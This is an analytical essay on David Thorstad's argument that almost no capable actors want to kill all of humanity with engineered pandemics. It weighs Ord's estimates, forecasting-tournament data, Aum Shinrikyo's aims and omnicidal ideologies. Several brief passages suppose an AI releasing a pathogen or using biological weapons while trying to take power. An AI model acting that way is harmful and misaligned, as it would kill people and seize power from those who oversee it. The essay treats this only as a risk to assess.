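# David Thorstad's objection that few actors want to kill all of humanity with biological weapons

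## The estimates of extinction risk that Thorstad disputes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues on his blog Reflective Altruism that common estimates of the risk of human extinction from engineered pandemics are too high. An engineered pandemic starts from a pathogen that people have altered, whether it escapes from a laboratory or somebody releases it on purpose. One of his reasons is that almost no group with the skill to try to kill every human wants to do so. His opponents mostly agree that such groups are rare, but they worry that biotechnology is becoming cheap enough, and AI models helpful enough, for even a very rare motive to be dangerous.

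Many of those opponents belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Thorstad is outside the movement but close to it. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) described himself as sympathetic to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and to maximising expected value, which means weighting each possible result by its probability. He disagrees with the movement about longtermism, roughly the view that in a large class of decisions the best option is the one that is best for the far future, and about whether humanity currently faces high levels of existential risk. So the dispute about pandemics is largely about how likely they are to cause extinction. Thorstad has said that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be frightening on many moral views, including his own.

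Thorstad examines such probabilities in a series of posts called "Exaggerating the risks". The early parts deal with climate change and with a report on power-seeking AI. Parts 9 to 17, which he wrote between the middle of 2023 and the end of 2024, cover biological risk. Parts 9 to 11 set out a dozen reasons for doubt, drawn from biosecurity experts, public health experts and policymakers. Part 12 examines estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, two researchers on biological risk. Thorstad finds many of their figures orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, but still poorly supported. Part 13, dated 29 December 2023, responds to Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known estimate in the debate. Thorstad (2024), in *Blog update*, lists the remaining posts, which respond to the philosopher Will MacAskill, discuss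 language models and draw lessons.

### Why killing everyone counts for so much more

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This distinction matters when comparing estimates, because Ord includes both outcomes while some forecasters consider only extinction.

Longtermists single out these outcomes because of an argument that goes back to Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He thought most people would see the largest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. Survivors of the lesser war could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so if the last 1% also died, almost everyone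 who might ever live would never be born.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) offers 10^52 as an example of how many people the future could contain. If that number is right, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a trillion trillion is worth 10^28 lives in expectation, vastly more than the number of people now alive. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, makes a milder version of this argument in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. It wants more money and attention for preventing the gravest biological disasters in particular, because those could endanger civilisation.

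On this view, a pandemic that killed seven billion people and left a billion to recover would be horrific but, by Parfit's distinction, less serious than extinction. Evidence that terrorists want to kill a great many people therefore doesn't settle much about extinction, because they may not want to kill everyone.

### Ord's two numbers

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 (about 3.3%), more than 300 times his figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. He wrote in 2020 about the next hundred years, so his estimates run to about 2120, though Thorstad gives the end date as 2100. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of roughly 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reports that many leading effective altruists put existential risk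 from all biological causes at between 1.0% and 3.3% by 2100.

The lower number is based on how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37%, so our survival would be unsurprising. The natural risk is therefore probably no higher than 1 in 2,000 per century, and could be far lower. Ord concedes that the argument fits pandemics imperfectly, since people now live closer together and travel more, but also have antibiotics and know that germs cause disease.

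Thorstad accepts the fossil evidence but asks where the 1 in 10,000 estimate comes from. He writes that nobody thinks 10,000 re-runs of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, commenting on a copy of Thorstad's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that one should imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. Byrnes's thought experiment is better, although he offers no number. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a post from the biosecurity team at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, unexpectedly supports Thorstad on natural extinction, putting its probability below one in a million. The gap between that figure and Ord's is smaller than it looks, because Ord thinks most of the remaining natural risk comes from permanent collapse rather than extinction.

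No record of surviving engineered pandemics exists to suggest that the risk is low, and Ord gives a further reason for alarm in an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020). Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and they kill their hosts only so far as killing helps them spread, whereas a person designing a weapon may be trying to kill. Ord doesn't attribute much of his 1 in 30 estimate to scientists who modify pathogens for research, since an escaped strain would probably still be too similar to the wild one to kill everybody. He finds state weapons programmes more alarming. But when Arden Koehler asked him whether more of the risk came from states or from omnicidal people and small groups, meaning those who want every human dead, he guessed that over the whole century more came from the omnicidal people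 and groups.

### The growing pool

Ord made that guess even though he also told Wiblin and colleagues that omnicidal groups are at present perhaps the least likely source of catastrophe, because they have far fewer resources than an army. His reason is the democratisation of biotechnology, the spread of biological tools and skills to more people as they become cheaper and easier to use. He said that work that once took a Nobel-level scientist can be within reach of students a few years later, and for some recent techniques he thought the delay was about one year. As the pool of capable people grows by a factor of "thousands or millions", it becomes more likely to include somebody who wants to kill everyone.

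Ord doesn't give a formula for this, but there is a simple one. If a fraction *p* of people are omnicidal, and *N* people have the means to cause extinction, the chance that at least one of the *N* is omnicidal is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When this chance is small, it is close to *p* times *N*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in 100 million is omnicidal, and that this fraction stays the same as more people gain the means. With 1,000 capable people, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. With a million it is about 1%, and with a billion it is close to certainty.

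The formula also helps show where the argument could fail. It treats motive and skill as independent, but years of scientific training may filter out people who want to kill everyone. More importantly, *N* has to count people who could complete an extinction-level attack, while Ord's evidence about students concerns single techniques. The number of people who can use a technique could rise greatly while the number who could kill everybody with it rises very little or not at all. The forum writer Vasco Grilo pointed out in reply to Byrnes that defences may also improve over the same decades.

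In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to the book, Ord kept the argument and added that language models were speeding the process up. He repeated that very few people want to deploy catastrophic biological weapons. He also welcomed faster vaccine development and better ways of detecting new pathogens, but gave no new estimate of the risk from pandemics.

Thorstad thinks that Ord describes a worry without arguing for it. In Part 13, he goes through *The Precipice* category by category. On laboratory research, he cites a thousand-page study, commissioned by the US government in 2014, in which the worst modelled outcome was 80 million deaths. On state weapons, he notes that Ord reports that the Soviet programme had 9,000 scientists but omits an expert's judgement that it never produced a weapon able to change the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggests that states might build a doomsday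 pathogen as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim at specific targets.

Ord asks what happens once the growing pool of capable people includes a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas. Thorstad denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity. He adds that Ord needed to show that advances in biotechnology will soon give such groups the means to do so, rather than that they have the motive.

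Giving that demonstration publicly and in full could help an attacker. Thorstad says he has had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had held back "quite a lot" when writing the chapter. He acknowledged the drawback, adding that nobody should simply trust people who claim to have heard frightening things. Outsiders may be unable to inspect the strongest evidence for a high estimate, if it exists. This gives them a reason to be unsure of the estimate, but only a weak reason to raise it.

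### What experts believe

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence depends partly on his claim that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's figure, which he called uncontroversial in the forum discussion. Several readers disagreed. ClimateDoc counted two papers in Part 10 with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. JWS, who generally admires Thorstad's work, asked how he could speak for most experts without any estimate of the proportion who were skeptical.

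Thorstad had some support in the thread. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and had spent 13 years on a biological advisory board in an EU member state, thought the risk was far below 1% unless countries unnecessarily spread dangerous agents and laboratories. Thorstad asked him to be more vocal. But one more expert's opinion doesn't answer the question about proportions. The studies Thorstad cites also deal mainly with present-day amateurs and terrorists, while Ord's estimate, as Byrnes observed, covers biology as people may practise it in 2085.

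In Part 11, Thorstad cites the low estimates that superforecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. JWS complained that Thorstad leaves out the much higher estimate from the tournament's specialists in biological risk, which rose slightly during the exercise while the superforecasters' estimate fell tenfold.

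*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's organiser, supports JWS's figures. It gives a median of 0.01% from superforecasters and 1% from biorisk experts for extinction by an engineered pathogen by 2100, where extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The two groups were much closer, at 0.8% and 3%, on the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the experts gave such a disaster about a one in three chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. Most of their disagreement, then, is about the gap Parfit described between killing very many people and killing everyone.

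The experts' 1% estimate is weak evidence either way. Of the 169 participants, 14 counted as biorisk experts. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through the Effective Altruism Forum. About 42% of the tournament's experts, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Williams states that the biorisk group is not a representative sample, and the team expected the group to be more worried than, say, people at a global health security conference. The superforecasters' estimates are also open to doubt, because they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years.

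The two groups also did not debate extinction by pathogen. The organisers feared that written reasoning about it might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked those questions only in private surveys before and after the tournament. The answers to the questions they did open to discussion seem hard to reconcile with the extinction figures. The median expert expected no biological attacks killing 100,000 people or more by 2050, while the superforecasters, who were supposed to be more optimistic, expected a small fraction of one. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or that the experts had in mind routes the questions did not cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

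Williams also compares the results with earlier estimates: a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, a 2021 forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus, and a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The tournament figures in this comparison add together the estimates for natural and engineered pathogens.

| Source | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 |
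| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2.05% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Tournament biorisk experts, 2022 | 1.01% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
| Metaculus, 2021 | 0.17% | Population down by more than 95% by 2100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.012% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.01% | "Infinite impact" by 2115 |

JWS concluded that an estimate of 1%, against Ord's 3.3%, is hardly deep scepticism. That seems right, since 1% is at the edge of Ord's margin of error, but the superforecasters' figure is some 300 times lower than Ord's. Thorstad's claim about most experts may still be true, because seven survey answers from a self-selected group don't refute it, but four panellists and seven authors aren't enough to establish it.

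Thorstad gives no estimate of his own, which frustrated another commenter, calebp, who wanted a starting estimate and the reasons for moving away from it. Thorstad has said elsewhere that he avoids giving personal probabilities in academic work because his arguments don't provide adequate grounds for one. That is consistent with his criticism of Ord, but readers can't tell whether he thinks the risk is ten times lower or a million times lower.

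More recent work has mostly focused on other quantities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asks specialists about epidemics that kill 100,000 people, which is far short of extinction. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* gives no total probability, but its author has come to think that biological threats, even exotic ones, are unlikely to cause human extinction directly. The author now attributes most of the existential risk to indirect routes, such as a pandemic so deadly that the survivors could never rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI that uses biological weapons while trying to take power.

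## Thorstad's argument from motives

In *Epistemics (Part 2: Examples)*, Thorstad (2023) thinks it is extremely rare for a serious group to have the technology, money and organisation to cause an extinction-level pandemic and also want to kill everyone. The post is part of a series on how effective altruists form and pass on beliefs, and measuring biological risk is not its main purpose. Thorstad accuses effective altruists of repeating two examples without examining them. One is the idea that a little more money would fix the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The other is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that Ord calls perhaps the best example of people who want global destruction.

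The argument about motives is therefore brief, and Thorstad neither names it nor sets it out in steps. "The motivational objection" is a convenient label. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Causing human extinction with a pathogen would take a sophisticated, well-funded group.
2. Many groups would like to kill most people, but very few sophisticated groups would like to kill everyone.
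3. The few that would like to kill everyone rarely have state-level capability, meaning the staff, money, laboratories and secrecy that only a government programme has usually commanded.
4. So a group with both the wish and the means is very unlikely.

The first three steps are empirical claims. The fourth follows from them even if motive and means aren't independent, because a group can't be more likely to have both than to have the rarer of the two. If one group in 1,000 wants extinction, at most one in 1,000 both wants it and can cause it. But this is only a proportion, and the risk to the world also depends on how many groups there are.

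### How good the premises are

Thorstad's opponents supply much of the support for premises 1 and 3. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, write that to kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote populations, defeat rare genetic resistance, and evade detection, cures and other countermeasures. They also cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one was deadly, the 2001 anthrax letter attack in the United States, which killed five people. They write that non-state groups have so far lacked the capability for a catastrophic biological attack, and that they know of no state programme that tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity.

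The two sides more or less agree about the means that actors have now. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that this could change in future decades as biotechnology becomes more accessible, and Ord shares that worry. The record ends in 2014, so it can't settle whether this will happen.

Premise 2 is the distinctive part of the objection, and it has less support. Thorstad writes that the world is "replete with groups that want to kill most of humanity", but Aum is the only one he discusses. In Part 13, however, he quotes with approval a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, which lists as a myth the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. If Jefferson and colleagues are right, even the wish to kill a great many people with a pathogen is uncommon. This doesn't weaken the motivational objection, which only requires omnicidal groups to be rare, but it suggests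 that Thorstad exaggerated the contrast between how many groups want to kill most of humanity and how many want to kill all of it.

His main evidence that omnicidal groups are rare is that effective altruists keep using the same example. He reasons that somebody would have used better ones if they existed. This is a fair point, though he leaves out that Millett and Snyder-Beattie then name an environmental group, the Gaia Liberation Front, that argued for human extinction. A shortage of examples is also weak evidence when there are few cases. Suppose only ten groups in history had been sophisticated enough to count. Even if each had a 10% chance of being omnicidal, there would be a 35% chance that none of them were.

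A more general argument, which Thorstad doesn't spell out, probably supports the premise better. A group needs to recruit scientists, raise money and stay together for years before it can attempt anything on this scale, and promising members a future makes that easier than promising them death. Aum appears to have promised its members a future.

### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara. According to Ord, it was active from 1984 to 1995 and attracted several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. On 20 March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Zanders (1999) reports thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. Ord counts 22 deaths across all the group's attacks with sarin and another nerve agent,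 VX. A court convicted Asahara of directing the subway attack, and Japan hanged him and six other members in July 2018.

All sides agree that Aum was willing to commit mass murder, but they disagree about whether it wanted to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum sought biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction". Ord writes in *The Precipice* that it "sought to bring about the destruction of humanity". Thorstad also quotes Rob Reid, who said on Sam Harris's podcast that the cult meant to bring about the end of the world and that only a lack of tools had stopped it.

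Thorstad replies that these claims are "demonstrably untrue" because Aum wanted nonbelievers to die and its own followers to live. His evidence comes from a book about the cult by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. Lifton writes that Asahara expected only himself and "a small band of followers" to survive Armageddon, and that these survivors were to shape the religion of the world afterward. Asahara also planned communes called Lotus Villages, which were to spread and bring salvation to Japan and eventually to humankind. A leading Aum physician said in a radio dialogue with Asahara that the cult would survive a third world war with its medical knowledge and supplies intact, and could rebuild the medical system from nothing.

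The passage about the small band of followers is the best of the three pieces of evidence, since it directly identifies who was supposed to survive. The other two are less conclusive than Thorstad suggests. Lifton describes the communes as a route to *peaceful* salvation, so they are weak evidence of what the cult hoped to achieve by killing. Thorstad says the cult's doctors were preparing it to survive a biological attack, but the physician he quotes was talking about a world war, and didn't say that Aum would start it. Even so, people who stockpile medical supplies and plan a new health system expect some people to survive.

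Other accounts of the cult's teaching agree with Lifton on the main point, describing a prophecy that Armageddon would come at the end of the century and that only the merciful would survive. In religious talk about the end of the world, the present world often ends and a chosen group inherits what follows. The mistake may have arisen because a writer who learns that an apocalyptic sect tried to make anthrax can easily take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction.

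There is less evidence about the biological programme itself. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that most writing on Aum covers either its chemical attacks or its strangeness. The main exception is a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, who drew on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The think tank CNAS introduces that study on its page *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) as an inquiry into how terrorists develop such weapons, which is a different question from what they want them for.

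The weapons are only weak evidence of the cult's aims. Sarin and VX are chemicals, and anthrax does not spread between people the way influenza does, so none of the weapons Ord mentions could have started a pandemic. This fits Thorstad's reading, but a group that wanted human extinction might also have started with whatever weapons it thought it could make.

On balance, Thorstad is right about Aum. Even JWS, who objected to his claims about expert opinion, thought Thorstad had handled the Aum example well. The error is worse in Millett and Snyder-Beattie than in Ord, because Ord's phrase "the destruction of humanity" could loosely describe a plan to kill nearly everyone, while their phrase "the express purpose of causing extinction" can't describe a plan that leaves survivors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give a reference for their sentence but no quotation or argument. Ord's wording is still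 misleading, because he uses Aum to show that some people do have a motive for global destruction.

The case also bears on premise 3. NTI describes Aum's biological programme as the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run, and it failed. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) draws a more worrying conclusion from the cult's chemical work, that weapons of mass destruction are not beyond the reach of terrorists. Both points can be correct, because Aum's success in making a weapon that killed thirteen people is little evidence that a similar group could make one capable of killing eight billion.

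### Why it matters that some were meant to survive

Thorstad gives two reasons why the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone matters here. One is moral and rests on Parfit's distinction. Aum planned to rebuild, so it isn't an example of a group that wants to kill everyone, the outcome longtermists themselves consider vastly worse.

His other reason is practical. He argues that it is much harder to make a pandemic that kills everyone outside a chosen group than one that kills everyone. The group would need some way of protecting itself, such as a bunker, a remote island or a vaccine. Most forms of protection would be available to other people too, so any that worked would probably save outsiders as well.

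The moral point is a sound criticism of how his opponents use the example, but it doesn't address the whole risk, because Ord's estimate covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. A mass-casualty actor, one that wants to kill very many people but expects or wants some to survive, could cause such a collapse even if it hoped civilization would recover. Asahara intended to rebuild the world, but his intention is no evidence that his followers could have done it.

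If it is harder to spare a chosen group than to spare nobody, attackers who try to spare themselves might fail and kill everyone by mistake. Eevee (2023) shared Thorstad's argument with effective altruists in a forum post, also titled *Epistemics*, and objected that a group like Aum might "overshoot and kill off humanity anyway". Eevee still agreed with Thorstad's main conclusion, and took the lack of a real example to suggest that terrorist groups that want to kill literally everyone are not a credible existential threat.

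How much this matters depends on how common the two kinds of group are. Suppose, for illustration, that for every capable group that wants everyone dead there are 100 that want most people dead, and that all of them are equally likely to attack. If 1% of the attacks by the 100 groups killed everyone by accident, those accidents would add as much risk as the one omnicidal group would if its attack were certain to succeed. Accidents therefore make up a larger share of the remaining risk when omnicidal groups are rarer relative to mass-casualty groups. Thorstad remarks that the world is full of groups that want to kill most people, which makes the problem worse for his argument. The problem is smaller if Jefferson and colleagues are right that the interest in mass-casualty attacks is largely a myth.

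There are good reasons to think the true chance of such an accident is far below 1%. The group would first need a pathogen capable of killing everyone, which Thorstad considers very difficult to make even on purpose. A group that wants survivors would also have no reason to try to reach the last few isolated people, and its own protection would have to fail along with everyone else's. Some people survived even one of the worst population collapses on record, in which European diseases killed about 98% of the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie report.

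However, a group whose confidence comes from prophecy may misjudge its own safety. Aum's leaders apparently believed they would survive a world war that destroyed global industry, and people who believe that might well release a biological weapon they couldn't survive. Thorstad's practical point shows that surviving may be harder than such a group realises, but not that the group would notice this and give up.

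One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own estimates indicates what the risk of extinction might be if nobody wanted to cause it. They extrapolate from how much rarer chemical and biological attacks have been at higher death tolls, and get a probability of 0.000014 that any one attack kills more than five billion people. They then assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale eventually lead to extinction, for example because society breaks down. The result is 1.4 in a million per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century.

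The calculation doesn't use attackers' motives, so the mistake about Aum doesn't affect it. Its result is more than 200 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. Neither side should rely on it heavily, because it extrapolates from small attacks to one that kills most of the world, and the figure of one tenth is a guess. But it illustrates that extinction could still happen in other ways even if Aum is not an example of a group that wanted to kill everyone.

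### Motive is not the missing evidence

Thorstad puts limited weight on motives. In Part 13, written seven months after the post on Aum, he discusses Ord's claim that a few sophisticated groups have wanted to cause an existential catastrophe. Before calling the claim false, he says the best thing to say about it is that "it isn't what is needed", because the missing evidence is about means. His main complaint about Ord's chapter would stand even if a historian proved that Asahara had wanted every human dead.

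This is consistent with his earlier argument. Deliberate extinction requires both motive and means, so Ord has to show that both are plausible, while Thorstad can resist a high estimate by showing that either is very unlikely. Thorstad argues mostly about means. In his May 2023 post, he promised to argue elsewhere that an extinction-level pandemic would be hard to engineer, and most of the evidence he recalls from Parts 9 to 11 concerns how hard it is to kill a species with disease, how well public health measures work, and how far the Soviet programme fell short. The claim about terrorists' interest in mass-casualty attacks is a rare exception that concerns motive.

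His later statements have a similar emphasis. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, hosts Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert asked him what made Ord's estimate of one in six for total existential risk implausible. He answered with base rates, saying he could name only one mammal species that disease had driven extinct, a rat on a single island. He added that humans are far more numerous and widely spread, and that they can make vaccines and go to sea in nuclear submarines. He also said that when a very senior effective altruist declined to describe the threat because the information was dangerous, he asked why they hadn't told the CIA and got no response.

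In October 2025 Thorstad described his planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, to Jacob Haimes in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He distrusts claims to have found one fatal flaw in longtermism, and wants to combine many overlapping challenges that each assume fairly little. He ranked pandemics second, after AI, among the risks he thinks longtermists exaggerate most, but did not mention attackers' motives. The motivational objection would suit such a book, since it lowers the estimated probability of one route to extinction and doesn't require ruling out the others.

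The argument from base rates can't fully replace the argument from motives. Natural extinctions help us estimate how hard it is to kill a whole species, but not how many people will try to kill all of humanity.

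## The reply that a few such actors may be enough

How many people would try to kill all of humanity depends partly on how much people vary. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the roughly 8 billion people now alive will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems or ambitions. One might want a murder-suicide on the largest possible scale. Another might have delusions about a duty to end the world, or might reach that decision through a private but internally consistent system of beliefs.

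People who give this reply accept most of what Thorstad says about motives. They argue that omnicidal actors could be extremely rare and still exist, and that one success would be enough. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that if millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, one person's irrational act, or even one person's error, could kill everyone.

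### Three ideologies and their examples

At present, a single person would find it much harder than a group to do harm on this scale, and the members of a group need a shared reason to do it. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore look for ideologies that could supply one, and find three plausible candidates.

"Cathartic utopianism" is the paper's term for the belief that the present world is corrupt and has to end so that a better one can begin. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Others accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal will remain. Only people who accept the end of all physical life and mean to bring it about themselves would count as omnicidal actors, and the paper's examples don't fit that description well. Aum Shinrikyo planned for survivors. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord was an American far-right militia. According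 to FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, its leader thought a race war would make Christ return sooner. Members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves, not outsiders. The paper can include such groups partly because its definition of existential terrorism covers a global collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

Extreme environmentalism, the belief that humanity or at least civilisation must end so that other species can flourish, offers a clearer case. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humankind an "alien species" and a "cancer". Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote its view that Gaia can survive "only through the extinction of the Humans as a species", and that engineered viruses could cause that extinction. The Front openly states an omnicidal aim, but both papers cite only its writings and report no actions it took. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church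 of Euthanasia Timeline* calls the Front "amorphous" and contrasts it with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which proposes only voluntary measures.

R.I.S.E., another radical environmental group, instead wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened revolutionaries, which makes it a mass-casualty actor. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group with that plan would avoid any method that left the planet uninhabitable. Some of their other environmental examples also did not seek extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, would have been satisfied with the end of civilisation, and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola spoke of a button that would kill millions of people rather than everyone.

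Strong negative utilitarianism holds that we should minimise suffering, however much happiness is lost. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart noticed that this could justify a "benevolent world-exploder" who painlessly ends all human life, since the dead can't suffer. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted the doctrine. FJehn describes a related movement, efilism, as the anti-natalist ideology behind the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence.

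So among the named groups, only the Gaia Liberation Front clearly wanted everyone dead, and it may have been little more than a manifesto. This supports Thorstad's premise that sophisticated omnicidal groups are very rare. It is less reassuring about individuals. FJehn summarises a typology that the existential-risk scholar Torres published in 2018, which has categories for apocalyptic terrorists, "misguided moral actors" and radical ecoterrorists that roughly match the three ideologies. It adds idiosyncratic actors, such as Eric Harris, one of the killers at Columbine High School in 1999, who wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. (Torres also lists two non-human types, hostile machine superintelligence and belligerent extraterrestrials.)

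Torres decides who belongs on the list by asking whether a person would press a button that instantly killed every human. This test usefully separates motive from means, and it rules out most terrorists, since a rebel who wants to free a country would not want to kill everyone in it. But pressing a button takes only a second, and many people who would do it in a moment of despair would never spend years on a difficult and dangerous project. The test therefore probably overstates how many omnicidal people pose a threat.

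### How much the need for a group protects us

Kallenborn and Ackerman find the need for collaborators somewhat reassuring. People join violent groups for many reasons, including family obligation, romance and thrill-seeking, but they assume that few of these reasons would lead someone to accept the death of everyone in the world. In most cases every member would have to believe in the aim, and there are far fewer ideologies that can persuade a group to want human extinction than personal reasons for one individual to want it.

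They rate the chance that terrorists will bring about such a catastrophe as "extremely low", at least for the near and medium future, but give no numerical estimate. An attack would need expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with a state sponsor, but they think future technology may lower these barriers considerably.

The rarity of omnicidal ideologies is reassuring partly because an attack now takes a team, whose members would have to be recruited to the cause. If one person could do the work alone, the handful of people among 8 billion with that aim might be enough. The rarity would also be less reassuring if a leader could hide the real aim from the people doing the work. Kallenborn and Ackerman's low estimate is therefore compatible with the reply to Thorstad, because both treat the motive as rare and differ only in their assumptions about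 the means.

### People who would not bother with small attacks

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, thinks past attacks tell us little about how common the motive is. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), he admits that he is making a strong claim, since the deadliest biological attack by a small group killed five people and he thinks a future one could kill everyone. He explains the difference by saying that the future attackers would be different people.

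Kaufman worries about people who believe that the planet would be better off without humans, whether for the sake of animals and ecosystems or because they care above all about preventing suffering. Such people could regard billions of deaths as a tragedy and still think that the world would be better on balance. Unlike terrorists, who use fear as a political tool, they have no reason to carry out a small attack, which would cause suffering without bringing extinction any closer ("they're not movie villains!"). They would have a reason to attack only if extinction came within reach, and nothing in the record would have revealed them beforehand.

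Given its assumption about motives, this is a good argument against relying on past attacks. It can't show that there are many such people, because one would expect the same lack of attacks whether there were thousands of them or none. Kaufman says the view is uncommon but "not that rare", and disproportionately common among engineering-minded people who are willing to trust "the moral math". He gives no figures for either claim. The second is important because, if true, it would mean that people with the motive are more likely than others to have the skill.

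There is also some evidence that people with extreme aims do carry out small attacks. The Palm Springs bomber apparently acted on an anti-natalist ideology and used a conventional weapon. Harris wanted mankind dead and attacked a school, though his motive was hatred and Kaufman's argument is about moral conviction. Two cases don't refute a claim about what most such people would do, but they suggest that the record of attacks includes some omnicidal people.

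Commenters on Kaufman's post disagreed about where the motive would come from. A user called titotal concluded that strict utilitarian philosophies, which are popular in effective altruism, might add to the risk. Somebody guided by emotion or loyalty is unlikely to want everyone dead, because that would include their own family, friends and country, but one wrong assumption could lead somebody who follows a calculation to want it. ParetoPrinciple replied that utilitarians seem consistently against extinction, and that people who favour it mostly come from outside the movement. Even a suffering-focused thinker whose calculation favoured extinction would know that another calculation might reverse the result.

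Titotal's point about family and country fits what we know about mass killing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanatical ideologies, which divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them". People who kill for an "us" want some people to survive. ParetoPrinciple's reply gives a reason for doubt, but not everybody who trusts a calculation will be that cautious. Neither commenter had data on how many people have reasoned their way to wanting extinction.

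### Grilo's estimate from terrorist deaths

On the day Kaufman published his post, Vasco Grilo published an estimate based on the kind of record that Kaufman distrusts. Grilo expressed deaths from terrorist attacks as a fraction of the world's population and used software to fit 111 types of probability distribution to them. Each fitted curve can be extended far beyond the data, to the point where an attack kills everyone. Grilo (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, puts the probability of such an attack at 4.35 × 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about one in 230 trillion.

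The answer depends heavily on the choice of curve, as Grilo acknowledges in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a 2024 follow-up that applies the method to conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000. The median curve gave a probability of zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5% a year. Grilo rightly dismisses 5%, because at that rate humanity would almost certainly have died out during those six centuries. He puts more weight on Pareto distributions, a type of power law in which events become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold rise in deaths. Fitting one to the 32 deadliest years gives about 9 × 10⁻¹² a year, while using nearly half of the years gives roughly 1 in 8,000, more than ten million times higher. Grilo prefers the lower figure because the deadliest years should be most informative about extreme events.

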